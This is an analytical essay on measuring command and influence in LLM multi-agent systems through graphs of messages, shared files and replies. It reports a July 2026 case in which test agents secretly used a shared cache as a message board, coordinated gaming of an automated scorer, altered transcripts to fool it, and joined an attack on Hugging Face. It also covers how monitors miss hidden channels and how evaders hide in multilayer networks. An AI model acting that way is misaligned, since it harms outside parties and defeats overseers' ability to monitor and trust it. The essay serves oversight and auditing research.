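*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system designed so that agents communicate only through a shared blackboard. A message broker, which receives messages and passes them to subscribers, has the same effect on the graph if the monitor records only which agents connect to it.

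If all thirteen agents in our tree read and write one board, the graph has fourteen nodes and 26 edges. Each agent is one step from the board and two steps from every other agent. The board ranks first on all four centralities, and the thirteen agents tie for second. Krackhardt's hierarchy, flow hierarchy and global reaching centrality are all 0, and trophic incoherence is 1 if the edges have equal weights. The director's edge to the board looks the same as a worker's, even if the director wrote every instruction there and the worker only corrected a spelling mistake.

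Deleting the board has the same drawback as deleting a message queue. Joining every writer to every reader gives 156 edges, one in each direction between every pair of agents.

### Turning file use into edges

To draw the right edges, a monitor needs a record of who wrote an entry, who read it, which version they read and when. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) builds on W3C PROV, a widely used standard for recording how data was produced. W3C PROV has separate classes for data, processes, and the people or programs responsible.

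Ordinary tools often keep only part of this information. Git, the usual program for tracking changes to code, records the author and time of each change but not who reads a file. If all the agents use one account, git doesn't show which agent made a change either. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) presents a tool that records how agents claim and divide work in a signed, append-only log inside git. The signatures and the ban on deletions make it harder to change the author of an entry later.

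Versions matter because several agents may edit the same file. Suppose the director writes a file with a section for each lead. The leads then open the file one after another, and each adds a section for its own three workers. All nine workers then read the finished file. The graph depends on which agents the monitor credits with writing what the workers read.

| Each reader gets an edge from | Edges | From the director | From the third lead |
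|---|---|---|---|
| The last agent to save the file | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| Every agent that had written in it | 42 | 12 | 9 |
| The author of the section meant for that reader | 12 | 3 | 3 |

Only the last row matches the real chain of command. The first row has the right number of edges but puts all nine workers under the third lead, only because that lead saved the file last. To produce the last row, the monitor needs a record of which section each reader used, which a log of file openings doesn't contain. Giving the director and each lead a separate file is easier. An ordinary log of reads and writes then produces the correct twelve edges, provided the agents keep to their own files.

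An experiment with shared memory shows why the monitor also needs times. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for saving named values. Two agents each held half of one calculation. No prompt mentioned other agents, and the agents could not send messages.

Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs when the prompt told them to "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 runs without those words. In 28 of the 50 runs without the instruction, at least one agent saved its half, but its partner had looked in the store at the first step, when it was empty, and didn't look again after the entry appeared. A graph that omits the times of reads and writes would contain a path from the writer, through the store, to a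 partner that never saw the entry.

The monitor must also cover files that nobody intended as a channel. In 129 of Destefanis and Aste's runs, an agent opened another agent's private prompt. Abrahamsson and colleagues point to a case from July 2026 in which supposedly isolated agents used a software cache as a message board.

### One graph or several

A monitor that logs messages and files can score each channel separately or combine them in one graph. Suppose the director instructs one lead by message, another through a file and the third through an issue board, while the leads instruct their workers by message. In the message graph, the director reaches four agents and global reaching centrality is 0.27. The file and board graphs have one edge each. The three graphs combined form the original tree, in which the director reaches all twelve agents and the score is 0.94.

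*Hiding in Multilayer Networks*, by Waniek, Michalak and Rahwan, compares two kinds of measures an analyst can use on networks where each layer is one kind of tie, such as friendship or work. Local measures rank people within each layer and judge them by their best rank in any layer, while global measures use all the layers at once. The evader keeps a direct link to everyone it wants to reach and chooses only which layer each link goes in.

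The experiments used generated networks of 2,000 people in three layers, and real data from social media, the Provisional IRA, an American law firm and a Danish computer science department. The evaders were people who ranked in the top ten on at least one measure. The researchers removed each evader's links to their contacts, used one of four simple rules to pick a layer for each new link, and compared the evader's rank before and after. On average, the global measures were much harder to evade than the local ones. No rule worked best against every measure.

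The researchers left out global degree, the number of different contacts across all layers, because the evader can't change its rank on that measure by choosing different layers. This is probably the most useful point for an auditor. The director still instructs three leads no matter how it divides its instructions among messages, files and boards.

Some of the fall in rank didn't depend on choosing layers well, because an evader who had been linked to the same person in several layers got only one of those links back. Even a random choice of layers was fairly effective. The networks were undirected, the evader knew little beyond its own contacts, and nobody measured influence. More importantly for shared files, the evader couldn't add a node or use a layer that the analyst didn't have. The result is a good reason to combine existing logs, but combining them doesn't cover a channel that nobody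 logs.

Adding times to the graph may also give an evader more options. In *Hiding in Temporal Networks*, Waniek, Holme and Rahwan (2021) studied centralities that account for when contacts happen, and concluded that hiding is to some extent easier in networks that change over time than in static ones. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by using times only to rule out impossible edges, such as a read that came before the write, and then computing an ordinary centrality on the remaining graph.

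### Reading is not obeying

A complete record of reads and writes can still overstate influence. In one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' runs, an agent saved its answer, 52, under the name "eighth_term". Another agent overwrote it with 77, the answer to a different problem. The first agent read the 77, noted that it was wrong and submitted 52. The rule for drawing edges counts this as influence by the second agent on the first.

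Such accidents can account for most of the edges. When a second researcher rebuilt the experiment with new wording, the small model GPT-5 nano read another agent's entry in 17 of 50 runs. In 61 of the 76 reads, the agent was looking up a name it had earlier used to save its own value. The two agents with the shared calculation never both got the right answer. If the monitor leaves out reads of names the reader had already used, only 2 of the 17 runs remain.

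*From Agent Traces to Trust* separates using data from depending on it, which is a stronger relation. A file log, like Zhao's observed edges, shows only use. Coding agents also read far more than they act on, and an agent that opens another agent's private prompt hasn't taken an order from it.

*CooperBench* (2026), a test of cooperation between coding agents, found that agents broke their commitments even when they communicated effectively. In Destefanis and Aste's study, teams of eight agents failed all ten runs of an eight-step invoice calculation because two agents had different instructions about when to round the figures. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled it.

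Abrahamsson and colleagues tested whether the entries mattered by giving each GPT-6 Astra agent a private store while keeping the prompts and tools the same. With a shared store, both agents in the pair had found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in a second, separately built version. With private stores, they never did. The entries affected the result, but neither agent was in charge. Each needed the other's number, so the graph has an edge in each direction between them, and a hierarchy score of 0 is correct for this pair.

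## The July 2026 message board: a coordinator outside the sanctioned network

A monitor can also miss a coordinator because its designers never expected the agents to communicate. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each one to work alone. About 1,200 of them turned a shared software cache into a message board, a case that Abrahamsson and colleagues mention. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

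Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to work out who had directed whom. Wijk and Cotra are from METR and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

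The sanctioned network, the one OpenAI had approved, has 1,200 nodes and no edges. Its global reaching centrality is 0 because no node can reach another. Krackhardt's hierarchy and flow hierarchy are both undefined because they divide zero by zero, and a program that prints 0 for an undefined result will make the group look perfectly flat.

### The founder and the coordinator

Many ExploitGym tasks turned out to have no solution. Agents stuck on them shared the aim of getting a passing score anyway. In the board's first hours, most messages were about finding valid solutions. From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began, most activity went into finding ways to trick the test's automated scorer.

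The board's founding agent posted its first message, a request for help, late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a larger budget, so it could run for longer. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. OpenAI redacted part of the new agent's name, which the investigators print as PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE[big] became the main coordinator of the agents' research into cheating.

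Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and had dropped to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. These figures are uncertain because they compare counts from two ways of recognising an assignment.

Agents that took on the coordinator's assignments often passed parts of the work to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

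### Message share and downstream reach

A tenth of the assignments can affect nearly a third of the agents, because delegation spreads the effect of a few messages. In the thirteen-agent tree, the director sends a quarter of the assignments but reaches everyone. If each lead had 30 workers instead of three, the director's share would fall to 3 of 93, or 3.2 per cent, but it would still reach everyone.

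A coordinator that delegates well will therefore look unimportant in a count of assignments, and even less important in a concentration index, where a share of 10 per cent adds only 0.01.

Reach is the better measure here, but 9 of 30 is a rough estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 48 per cent, or about 200 to 575 of the 1,200 agents. An agent also counts as downstream even if it received such work only once in several days and spent the rest of its time on its own projects.

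A chain of assignments also doesn't prove that every agent in it was doing what the coordinator intended. Suppose the coordinator tells one agent to test a program, and that agent later asks a second agent to look after its backups. A path runs from the coordinator to the second agent, even though the second agent has done nothing the coordinator asked for.

An auditor most needs to compare the coordinator's reach with that of other agents. Global reaching centrality is roughly the highest reach in the group minus the average reach. If the coordinator reached 30 per cent of the group and nobody else reached anyone, the score would be about 0.30. If the average agent reached 25 per cent, it would be about 0.05. The second case is plausible because agents on the board constantly asked each other to do things, and Wijk and colleagues give a figure only for the coordinator. The 9 in 30 is therefore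 good evidence that the coordinator had influence, but weak evidence of how steep the hierarchy was.

The centre of the network also moved. The coordinator gave some orders during the attack on Hugging Face but didn't lead it. The search that led to the attack apparently began with a post by the founder, and on 11 July other agents took over dividing the attackers into specialised groups. By 13 July yet another agent had become an important coordinator. A graph of the whole week would probably look less hierarchical than a graph of any one day, as it would for any group that rotates its director.

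### Recruiters

Some of the coordinator's experiments needed agents that would risk failing their own tasks. Often it appointed a long-running agent to recruit them instead of approaching them itself. The recruiter looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part.

In one such project, the coordinator revived another agent's idea after the first attempts had gradually stopped. The coordinator put two agents in charge, and later a third, and told them to find volunteers. Many attempts failed before one recruit produced a useful result, with technical help from several other agents.

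In a graph of assignments, the coordinator has an edge to each recruiter and none to the volunteers, much like a director behind a relay. Unlike a pure relay, though, a recruiter decides whom to approach and how hard to press them. If an auditor deleted the recruiters and connected the coordinator directly to the volunteers, the coordinator would appear to have made those decisions too. It is safer to keep the recruiters in the graph and measure reach through them.

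The volunteers also had some say. One promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would "save hundreds". At one point the volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It seems to have decided to go ahead, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it did. The volunteer appealed more to the group's authority than to the coordinator's, which an edge from one agent to another can't represent.

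### Holds and vetoes

Agents could also direct each other by placing a hold (asking everyone to leave something alone), vetoing a proposal, or claiming to own a shared file or task. Nobody had appointed them to do any of this, so a hold worked only if the others complied.

The agents often gave each other a chance to object before acting. In one team, only agent B was allowed to write a certain shared file. The file vanished and B didn't answer. Agent D had a copy, but it first looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar case, then announced a countdown and replaced the file only when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and left the replacement in place. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

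Other holds failed. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, which was too short for anyone to respond. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its hold. A third noted that many agents were violating a hold and decided to keep to it anyway.

Such conventions are a problem for any score based on messages, because a successful hold reduces activity. When D announced its countdown, every teammate that read the message could have stopped it, and they allowed it by staying silent. The log therefore contains D's announcement but no edge from any of them. A veto does add an edge, but a message count gives it the same weight as a greeting.

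A hold that 50 agents read and respect is strong evidence of control, but the message graph would look the same if all 50 ignored it. To score holds properly, a monitor would therefore have to record what each one covered and whether anyone then broke it.

### Joining without orders

The attack on Hugging Face offers another way to estimate how much of the group's behaviour came from orders. An AI analyst read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and tagged the reason or reasons each one gave.

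| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to a task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

A quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment and the other three-quarters gave only their own reasons, so the group had a partial chain of command.

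As a measure of command, the figure of 25 could be too high because it includes division of labour, in which an agent may have chosen its own part. It could also be too low because it leaves out any agent that followed an order without mentioning it. The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part, with or without orders. Much of this probably has a common cause, since agents with the same model and the same problem may well reach the same decision without any instruction. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they faced similar tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198, out of 898,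 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

Agents also acted on information without being ordered to. After one agent made a technical discovery and another posted a way to reproduce it, hundreds of agents left their projects and joined the attack. By the definition of effective control, an agent that posts such a discovery has a lot of control for a few hours, but a graph of assignments doesn't show any of it.

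### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large part of the group stopped running at once. An AI analyst had named eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven had stopped by early that morning. Activity on the board then fell sharply. This looks like an accidental removal test in which the work stopped once the leaders were gone.

Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs, because so many ended together, but they didn't examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. If they are right, the coordinators left because their runs were ended, not because the project was failing.

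But many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment. If 60 per cent of a group stops and the rest carry on as before, traffic falls by 60 per cent whether or not anyone was in charge. The agents had also found little in the attack that helped them understand the scorer. The investigators attribute the decline to both the exits and the lack of useful results, and the two effects can't be separated using total traffic alone. On 13 July Hugging Face shut out the agents that remained.

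PHASEONE[big] is an even weaker test. It had asked other agents to look for a particular link between Hugging Face and their own tasks. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest. Its transcript ends shortly afterwards. Poor results may explain both its departure and the others' loss of interest.

The coordinator's earlier decline is also hard to interpret. Its share of assignments fell from 20 to 5 per cent while the board grew busier, which suggests that the group no longer depended on it. But OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and they could have made the board busier regardless of who led the group.

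A fairer comparison would follow only the agents that were running both before and after 01:30. If agents with unfinished work from a lost coordinator slowed down more than the others, the coordinators probably mattered. An even cleaner test would remove a few coordinators on purpose and leave all the other agents running.

### What counts as a message

The copy of the board contains about 1.2 million entries that begin with the agents' usual marker. Most are pieces of files rather than ordinary messages, because agents had to split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. The table covers the entries from 7 to 13 July.

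| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Pieces of 5,161 files | 972,978 |
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Unclassified | 75,169 |

A monitor that counts entries mostly measures who uploads files. The average file takes up about 190 entries, so two files add more entries than 300 assignments. If the coordinator sent 300 assignments, they would make up only 0.03 per cent of all entries and 0.4 per cent of the classified messages, even though it accounted for 10 per cent of assignments and had a 30 per cent reach. Counting raw entries therefore badly biases a hierarchy score. As with padding, the score rises if one agent uploads most of the files and falls if every agent uploads some.

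Counting each file once fixes this, but the result also depends on which non-file messages an auditor counts. Wijk and colleagues put the number of these messages at about 63,000, and one of their tables gives 63,363. That figure is the sum of the rows for information, questions and results, and it leaves out the 3,810 coordination messages, which include assignments, holds and vetoes. An auditor who treated the 63,363 as the complete record would omit many of the messages that best show who was directing whom.

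The sorting rules classified messages mainly by their opening word, which does not always indicate a message's purpose. One of the coordinator's assignments opens with the agents' abbreviation for a reply, so the rules would classify it as information instead of an order. This mistake lowers the coordinator's rank in a graph of orders.

The rule for finding messages addressed to a particular agent had a similar flaw. It found 24,778 messages, which the investigators suspect is far too few. It accepted only messages that opened with a word for a response, such as "answer" or "reply". Two printed assignments from the coordinator open with "assign" and "coord", so the rule misses both. A graph of the messages it found would be missing many orders but still include many return edges, so it could easily show the coordinator mainly as a receiver.

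Identifying the nodes also took time. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A monitor that made the same mistake would leave the coordinator out of the graph. Agents could also post under each other's names, and one reported doing so by accident. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically on 13 July, but only 19 had posted keys by the end of that day, and they signed just 429 messages. The investigators matched names to transcripts and concluded that each name usually belonged to one agent.

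They also tried to weight messages by their effect. An AI classifier rated each message from 1 to 5 by how much it had changed what its reader did, and they squared the ratings. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of all messages concerned the attack, but about 90 per cent of the highly important ones did. The top-rated post of the whole period was a bundle of code, which again suggests that a graph of orders leaves out much of the influence on the board. The ratings are based on what readers wrote and did afterwards, so they can't show what a reader would have done without the message.

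### Missing transcripts

The board shows what agents posted. The investigators needed transcripts to find out who read a message and acted on it, and for most of their work they had too few.

OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues transcripts from about 285 agents that showed signs of involvement in the intrusion, and later estimated that these covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The final set came from a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check it, an AI analyst tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that had posted them. It found the exact action that had posted 93 of the messages and likely senders for six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that, because of gaps in the transcripts, it captured just over 90 per cent of the activity itself.

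Missing transcripts reduce reach more than they reduce message share. Suppose each agent has a 30 per cent chance of being in the set. Both agents in an assignment are then present 9 per cent of the time, and all three agents in a chain from coordinator to recruiter to volunteer only 2.7 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent coverage, the figures are 81 and 73 per cent. A score based on the early set would therefore tend to measure small, unconnected pieces of the hierarchy.

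The early set was also biased, because OpenAI had selected its transcripts for signs of the intrusion. It would over-represent the agents that led the attack compared with a coordinator that spent most of its time on other work. Adding more transcripts selected the same way wouldn't have corrected this.

The remaining gaps in the final set are small, but some transcripts stop too early. Recruiters looked for agents that were close to the end of their runs, so the missing endings could include the moments when volunteers did or didn't do what they had promised.

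The timing is also uncertain, because the transcripts didn't give the time of each action and the investigators had to estimate it. In their main test, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and nine in ten were within about a minute, but the worst was nine hours off. An error of a minute hardly matters for a project that lasts two days, but when a veto has a 40-second deadline, it can affect whether the agent appears to have ignored the veto or not to have seen it in time.

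The board may be incomplete. OpenAI estimates that this part of the cache held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the cache system, and agents also exchanged some files elsewhere. Even a few missing exchanges can matter if a coordinator made them, because one unlogged edge can cut off everyone below it in the recorded network.

### Altered transcripts

The agents had altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said their aim was to fool an automated scorer. None of these alterations was an attempt to disguise who was in charge.

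The altered entries probably have little effect on a message-based score, because they were in records of the commands that agents ran, while the assignments were on the board. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages there but never saw one succeed. They can't rule out later changes, because OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a week after the period they studied.

Altered commands would distort a measure of obedience more than the estimate of reach. If an agent accepts an assignment and its transcript shows the right command, a monitor that checks obedience counts a successful order even if the agent ran something else. About two of the 30 sampled transcripts should contain altered entries. If both were wrong about the agent's assignments, the true count used to estimate reach would be between 7 and 11 instead of 9. That error is much smaller than the one from sampling only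 30 agents.

The 7 per cent figure is a lower bound because the classifier missed at least one case, that of the board's founder, and subtler changes would have been harder to find.

### Reliance on AI analysts

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced over a thousand pages of reports, but they also made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

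More seriously for a study of hierarchy, Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often took the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and worried that the analysts exaggerated how coordinated those agents were. Agents on the board often talked about owners, teams and deadlines, and an analyst that takes such talk at face value will find more structure than there was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them on purpose.

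The investigators searched all the transcripts once for team structures and once for large joint projects, but had no time to read much of the results. The evidence most relevant to the hierarchy is therefore among the least examined. OpenAI also set the dates they could study and redacted some quantities. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they flag, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

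### OpenAI's account

OpenAI puts more weight on self-organisation in its own description. It calls the group a "complex and amorphous collective" in which agents divided the work among themselves and adopted goals from one another. Its main example of command is the agent that led part of the attack on 11 July. That agent asked the others to hold while it prepared the next step, and they did. OpenAI also quotes a complaint about agents that ignored requests to pause.

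The outside investigators give the coordinator a larger role. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary with the same title as the full report, writes that PHASEONE[big] "orchestrated a significant fraction" of the research into cheating. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis. An agent can coordinate a good part of one project while the group as a whole has no leader, and the coordinator's 10 per cent of assignments and 30 per cent reach fit that description. Greenblatt's phrase would be misleading only if applied to everything on the board.

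The accounts also cover different periods. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the first message boards to training runs in May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders connected it to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the board existed or understand why the communication mattered.

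By then some staff had seen the messages, but the people who had to decide how to respond didn't understand that agents were communicating with one another. When agents are supposed to be isolated, a monitor can reveal such communication without a hierarchy score by counting the agents that read something another agent wrote. The expected count is zero, so even a handful is a reason to investigate.

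## Moltbook: a public agent network with its controllers off the graph

Moltbook is a public forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with agents posting in topic communities, commenting and voting, while humans are supposed to just watch. Unlike the July message board, where one company ran every agent, Moltbook has agents run by thousands of different people, none of whom appear as nodes in the graph.

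Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Owners configure an agent through text files such as SOUL.md and HEARTBEAT.md, which set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, according to 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of harmful posts on the site. The framework runs the agent on a regular schedule, called a heartbeat. Each time, the agent reads the site and decides whether to do anything. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives a minimum interval of four hours, while *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a default of 30 minutes. An owner can also tell the agent to post something right away.

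### The reply graph

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) uses data from the site's first three and a half days. Its graph has 5,981 agents and 70,145 directed edges, with an edge from one agent to another whenever the first replied to something the second had written.

Agents replied to 11.7 others on average, but the median agent replied to only one, so a few very active agents wrote to a large share of the site. Incoming replies were spread more evenly, with the same mean but a median of 6. Busy agents tended to be linked to quiet ones (the correlation between the link counts of connected agents was −0.21), which Holtz describes as a hub-and-spoke pattern.

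Reciprocity, the share of edges with a matching edge in the other direction, was 0.197. Li's study and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) both found far lower reciprocity.

| Study | Agents in graph | What creates an edge | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 5,981 | A comment on a post or a reply to a comment | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 14,067 | A top-level comment on a post | 1.0% |
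| Li | 22,620 | A comment on a post, linked to the post's author | 1.1% |

Much of this gap probably comes from how the studies define an edge. When an agent answers a comment under its own post, Holtz's graph gains a return edge, but the other two graphs gain no edge. His figures imply about 8,200 replies to comments and about 6,900 pairs of agents with edges in both directions, so these answers could account for most of the pairs. The studies also cover different periods, and Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post, so their graph may be missing some return edges.

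The choice affects claims that agents socialise differently from people. Li compares 1.1 per cent with 20 to 30 per cent for typical human networks and calls the difference 23-fold. Holtz's 19.7 per cent is just below that range, though he compares it with a higher human range of 30 to 70 per cent.

### Tests against human and random networks

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, used nearly the same rule as Holtz to build a larger graph, with 17,417 agents and 161,320 edges. The graph had about as many edges as expected for a human network of that size. But linked agents were more likely to share a neighbour than linked people were in nearly all the human networks, and hubs linked mainly to less connected agents.

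Such patterns can arise simply because some agents are much more active than others. To check, Hou and Ji shuffled the edges at random while keeping each agent's number of incoming and outgoing edges. The real graph was more clustered than the shuffled ones, split more clearly into communities and had a stronger hub-and-spoke pattern. The share of agents in the largest connected part was about the same in both, so it mostly reflects how active the agents were.

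In a random sample of 5,000 agents, connected groups of three were rarer than in the shuffled graphs. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, since the full graph was more clustered than the shuffled ones.

The test's main limitation for an auditor is that shuffling leaves the same agents as hubs. So it can show that hubs link to quiet agents more often than they would by chance, but not why an agent became a hub or whether anyone follows it.

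### Attention is not command

An edge in these graphs means that one agent replied to another. Price and colleagues call this attention flow, but a reply may not show attention, because a script can paste an advertisement under a post without processing the post. Holtz found that 34 per cent of messages were exact copies of others, including thousands of advertisements for a cryptocurrency.

Edge direction is also a problem for a hierarchy score, because a post may influence an agent that replies to it, but the edge runs from that agent to the post's author. Suppose twelve agents comment on one author's posts and nobody else interacts. Global reaching centrality is 0.007 if the edges run from commenters to author, and 1 if they run from author to commenters. For a spam account that comments on posts by twelve different authors, the two scores are swapped.

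So an auditor has to choose between a graph that ranks prolific commenters highest and one that ranks popular authors highest. Price and colleagues scored each agent as a hub, which comments on sought-after authors, and as an authority, whose posts attract hubs. No agent was in both the top twenty hubs and the top twenty authorities. One leading authority received comments from 288 agents and commented on the posts of only 12.

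Price and colleagues consider the low reciprocity consistent with a mostly hierarchical structure. That is reasonable if hierarchy means unequal attention, but none of the 288 commenters had to do what the author wanted. (Low reciprocity doesn't guarantee a high flow-based score either, since longer cycles lower those scores too.)

Attention can still be worth measuring for security. 10a Labs classified about 1.5 per cent of 228,684 posts as malicious, including attempts to steal passwords and to make agents run harmful commands. A score based on attention helps to identify who could spread such instructions most widely, but it can't show whether readers obey them.

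### Control from outside

Owners instruct their agents through a private chat or a configuration file, so the reply graph has no edge for those instructions. If an owner tells an agent to found a religion, the graph shows the replies to the agent but not the owner. Moltbook produced a religion, Crustafarianism, which attracted worldwide press coverage, as did posts about machine consciousness and manifestos against humanity. Li traced six such themes to the first account that posted about each and found that none of those accounts had clearly automatic posting times.

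Owners can also influence agents without dictating posts. Luo and colleagues compared the posts of 10,659 agents with their owners' tweets on 43 features of topic, values, mood and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than chance would predict on 37 of the features. The median correlation was only 0.067, so this is weak evidence about any single agent. The resemblance persisted among agents with no public profile text, which suggests that it doesn't come only from personas that owners deliberately wrote.

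### The timing method

Li tried to find the agents whose owners were prompting them directly. An agent that acts only on its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person who intervenes at odd moments should make the intervals irregular. The method has four steps:

1. Take all of an agent's posts in order of time. Leave out comments, because an agent may write those in response to others.
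2. Calculate the gaps between successive posts and discard any under one second, which are probably duplicates.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation, which is 0 for perfectly even gaps.
4. Classify the agent as autonomous if the result is below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it is above 1. Anything in between is ambiguous.

Li applied this only to agents with at least five posts, which were 9,838 of the 55,932 in the data. Li classified 15.3 per cent of these as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as ambiguous.

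The first category is too narrow, because an agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If it wakes at perfectly even intervals and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before, then

Coefficient of variation = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts half the times it wakes scores 0.71 and counts as ambiguous, even though nobody has intervened. It scores below 0.5 only if it posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes.

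This kind of skipping can't push the long-run value above 1, but an interruption can. Moltbook went offline around the start of February after a security breach. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after it. The agent scores about 1.5 if the outage leaves a 44-hour gap between posts, and over 1.9 if the gap is 68 hours. Either way, Li's rule would classify a perfectly regular agent as human-influenced.

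The data show some sign of this. In three-day windows after the restart, 39 to 48 per cent of agents counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3 per cent over the full two weeks. The outage can't be the whole explanation, though, because the figure was only 9.2 per cent in the window from 30 January to 2 February.

### Does the outage validate the method?

Li had no list of agents known to be autonomous or human-run, so the main check was agents' activity after the outage. The site had reset every agent's login credentials. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of authors on the site had irregular timing, and Li concludes that human-influenced agents came back first. But Li also reports a jump in regular agents over the three days after the restart, which Li attributes to scheduled agents resuming before their owners did. The two figures cover different periods and could both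 be right, but the explanations conflict.

The reset is a poor way to separate the groups because the owner of a scheduled agent would also have had to log it in again. An early return may only mean that the owner was paying attention.

Even the length of the outage is unclear. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the same paper are 68 hours apart. Price and colleagues recorded 7,899 posts on 2 February, when, according to those times, the site should have been offline.

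Li also found that timing was unrelated both to signs of human involvement in the posts, such as promotional language, and to features of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li interprets this as evidence that the signals capture different kinds of influence. That is possible, but two independent checks still failed to support the method.

Regular timing can also be a sign of outside control. Li treats it as evidence of autonomy in posts but of a human controller in comments. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments that Li collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes from this precision that one person was running all four accounts by script. This is plausible, but the comments varied more in content than usual, which Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator.

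### Two rules on the same agents

Luo and colleagues worried that human-controlled accounts might explain why agents resembled their owners, so they flagged suspicious agents in two ways and repeated their analysis without them.

Their first rule looks for signs of a human day. It flags an agent that meets at least three of four conditions:

- Under 10 per cent of its posts appear between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern Time.
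- It is inactive for more than 12 hours in a row.
- Its hourly number of posts is among the most variable tenth of the sample.
- Over 90 per cent of its posts appear at weekends.

The first rule flagged 942 agents (8.8 per cent). The second rule, Li's threshold of 1 for the coefficient of variation, flagged 2,142 (20.1 per cent).

Both percentages are much lower than Li's 54.8, mainly because their denominator includes agents the rules can't flag. The rules can flag only agents with at least three posts, about 4,197 of the 10,659. Of those, the first rule flagged 22 per cent and the second flagged 51 per cent, which is close to Li's result. This agreement doesn't show that either figure is correct, because it comes from applying the same threshold to much the same population.

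Applied to the same agents, one of the two rules flagged more than twice as many as the other. Between 51 and 73 per cent of the agents that could be flagged met at least one rule, depending on how much the two flagged groups overlap. Nobody can say which rule is better without knowing which agents people really controlled.

Each rule can also fail. An owner in India may be awake and prompting an agent while it is night in New York, so the first rule could miss that agent. The second can flag an agent whose computer was switched off for a day. An agent with three posts has only two gaps between them, too few to judge how regularly it posts.

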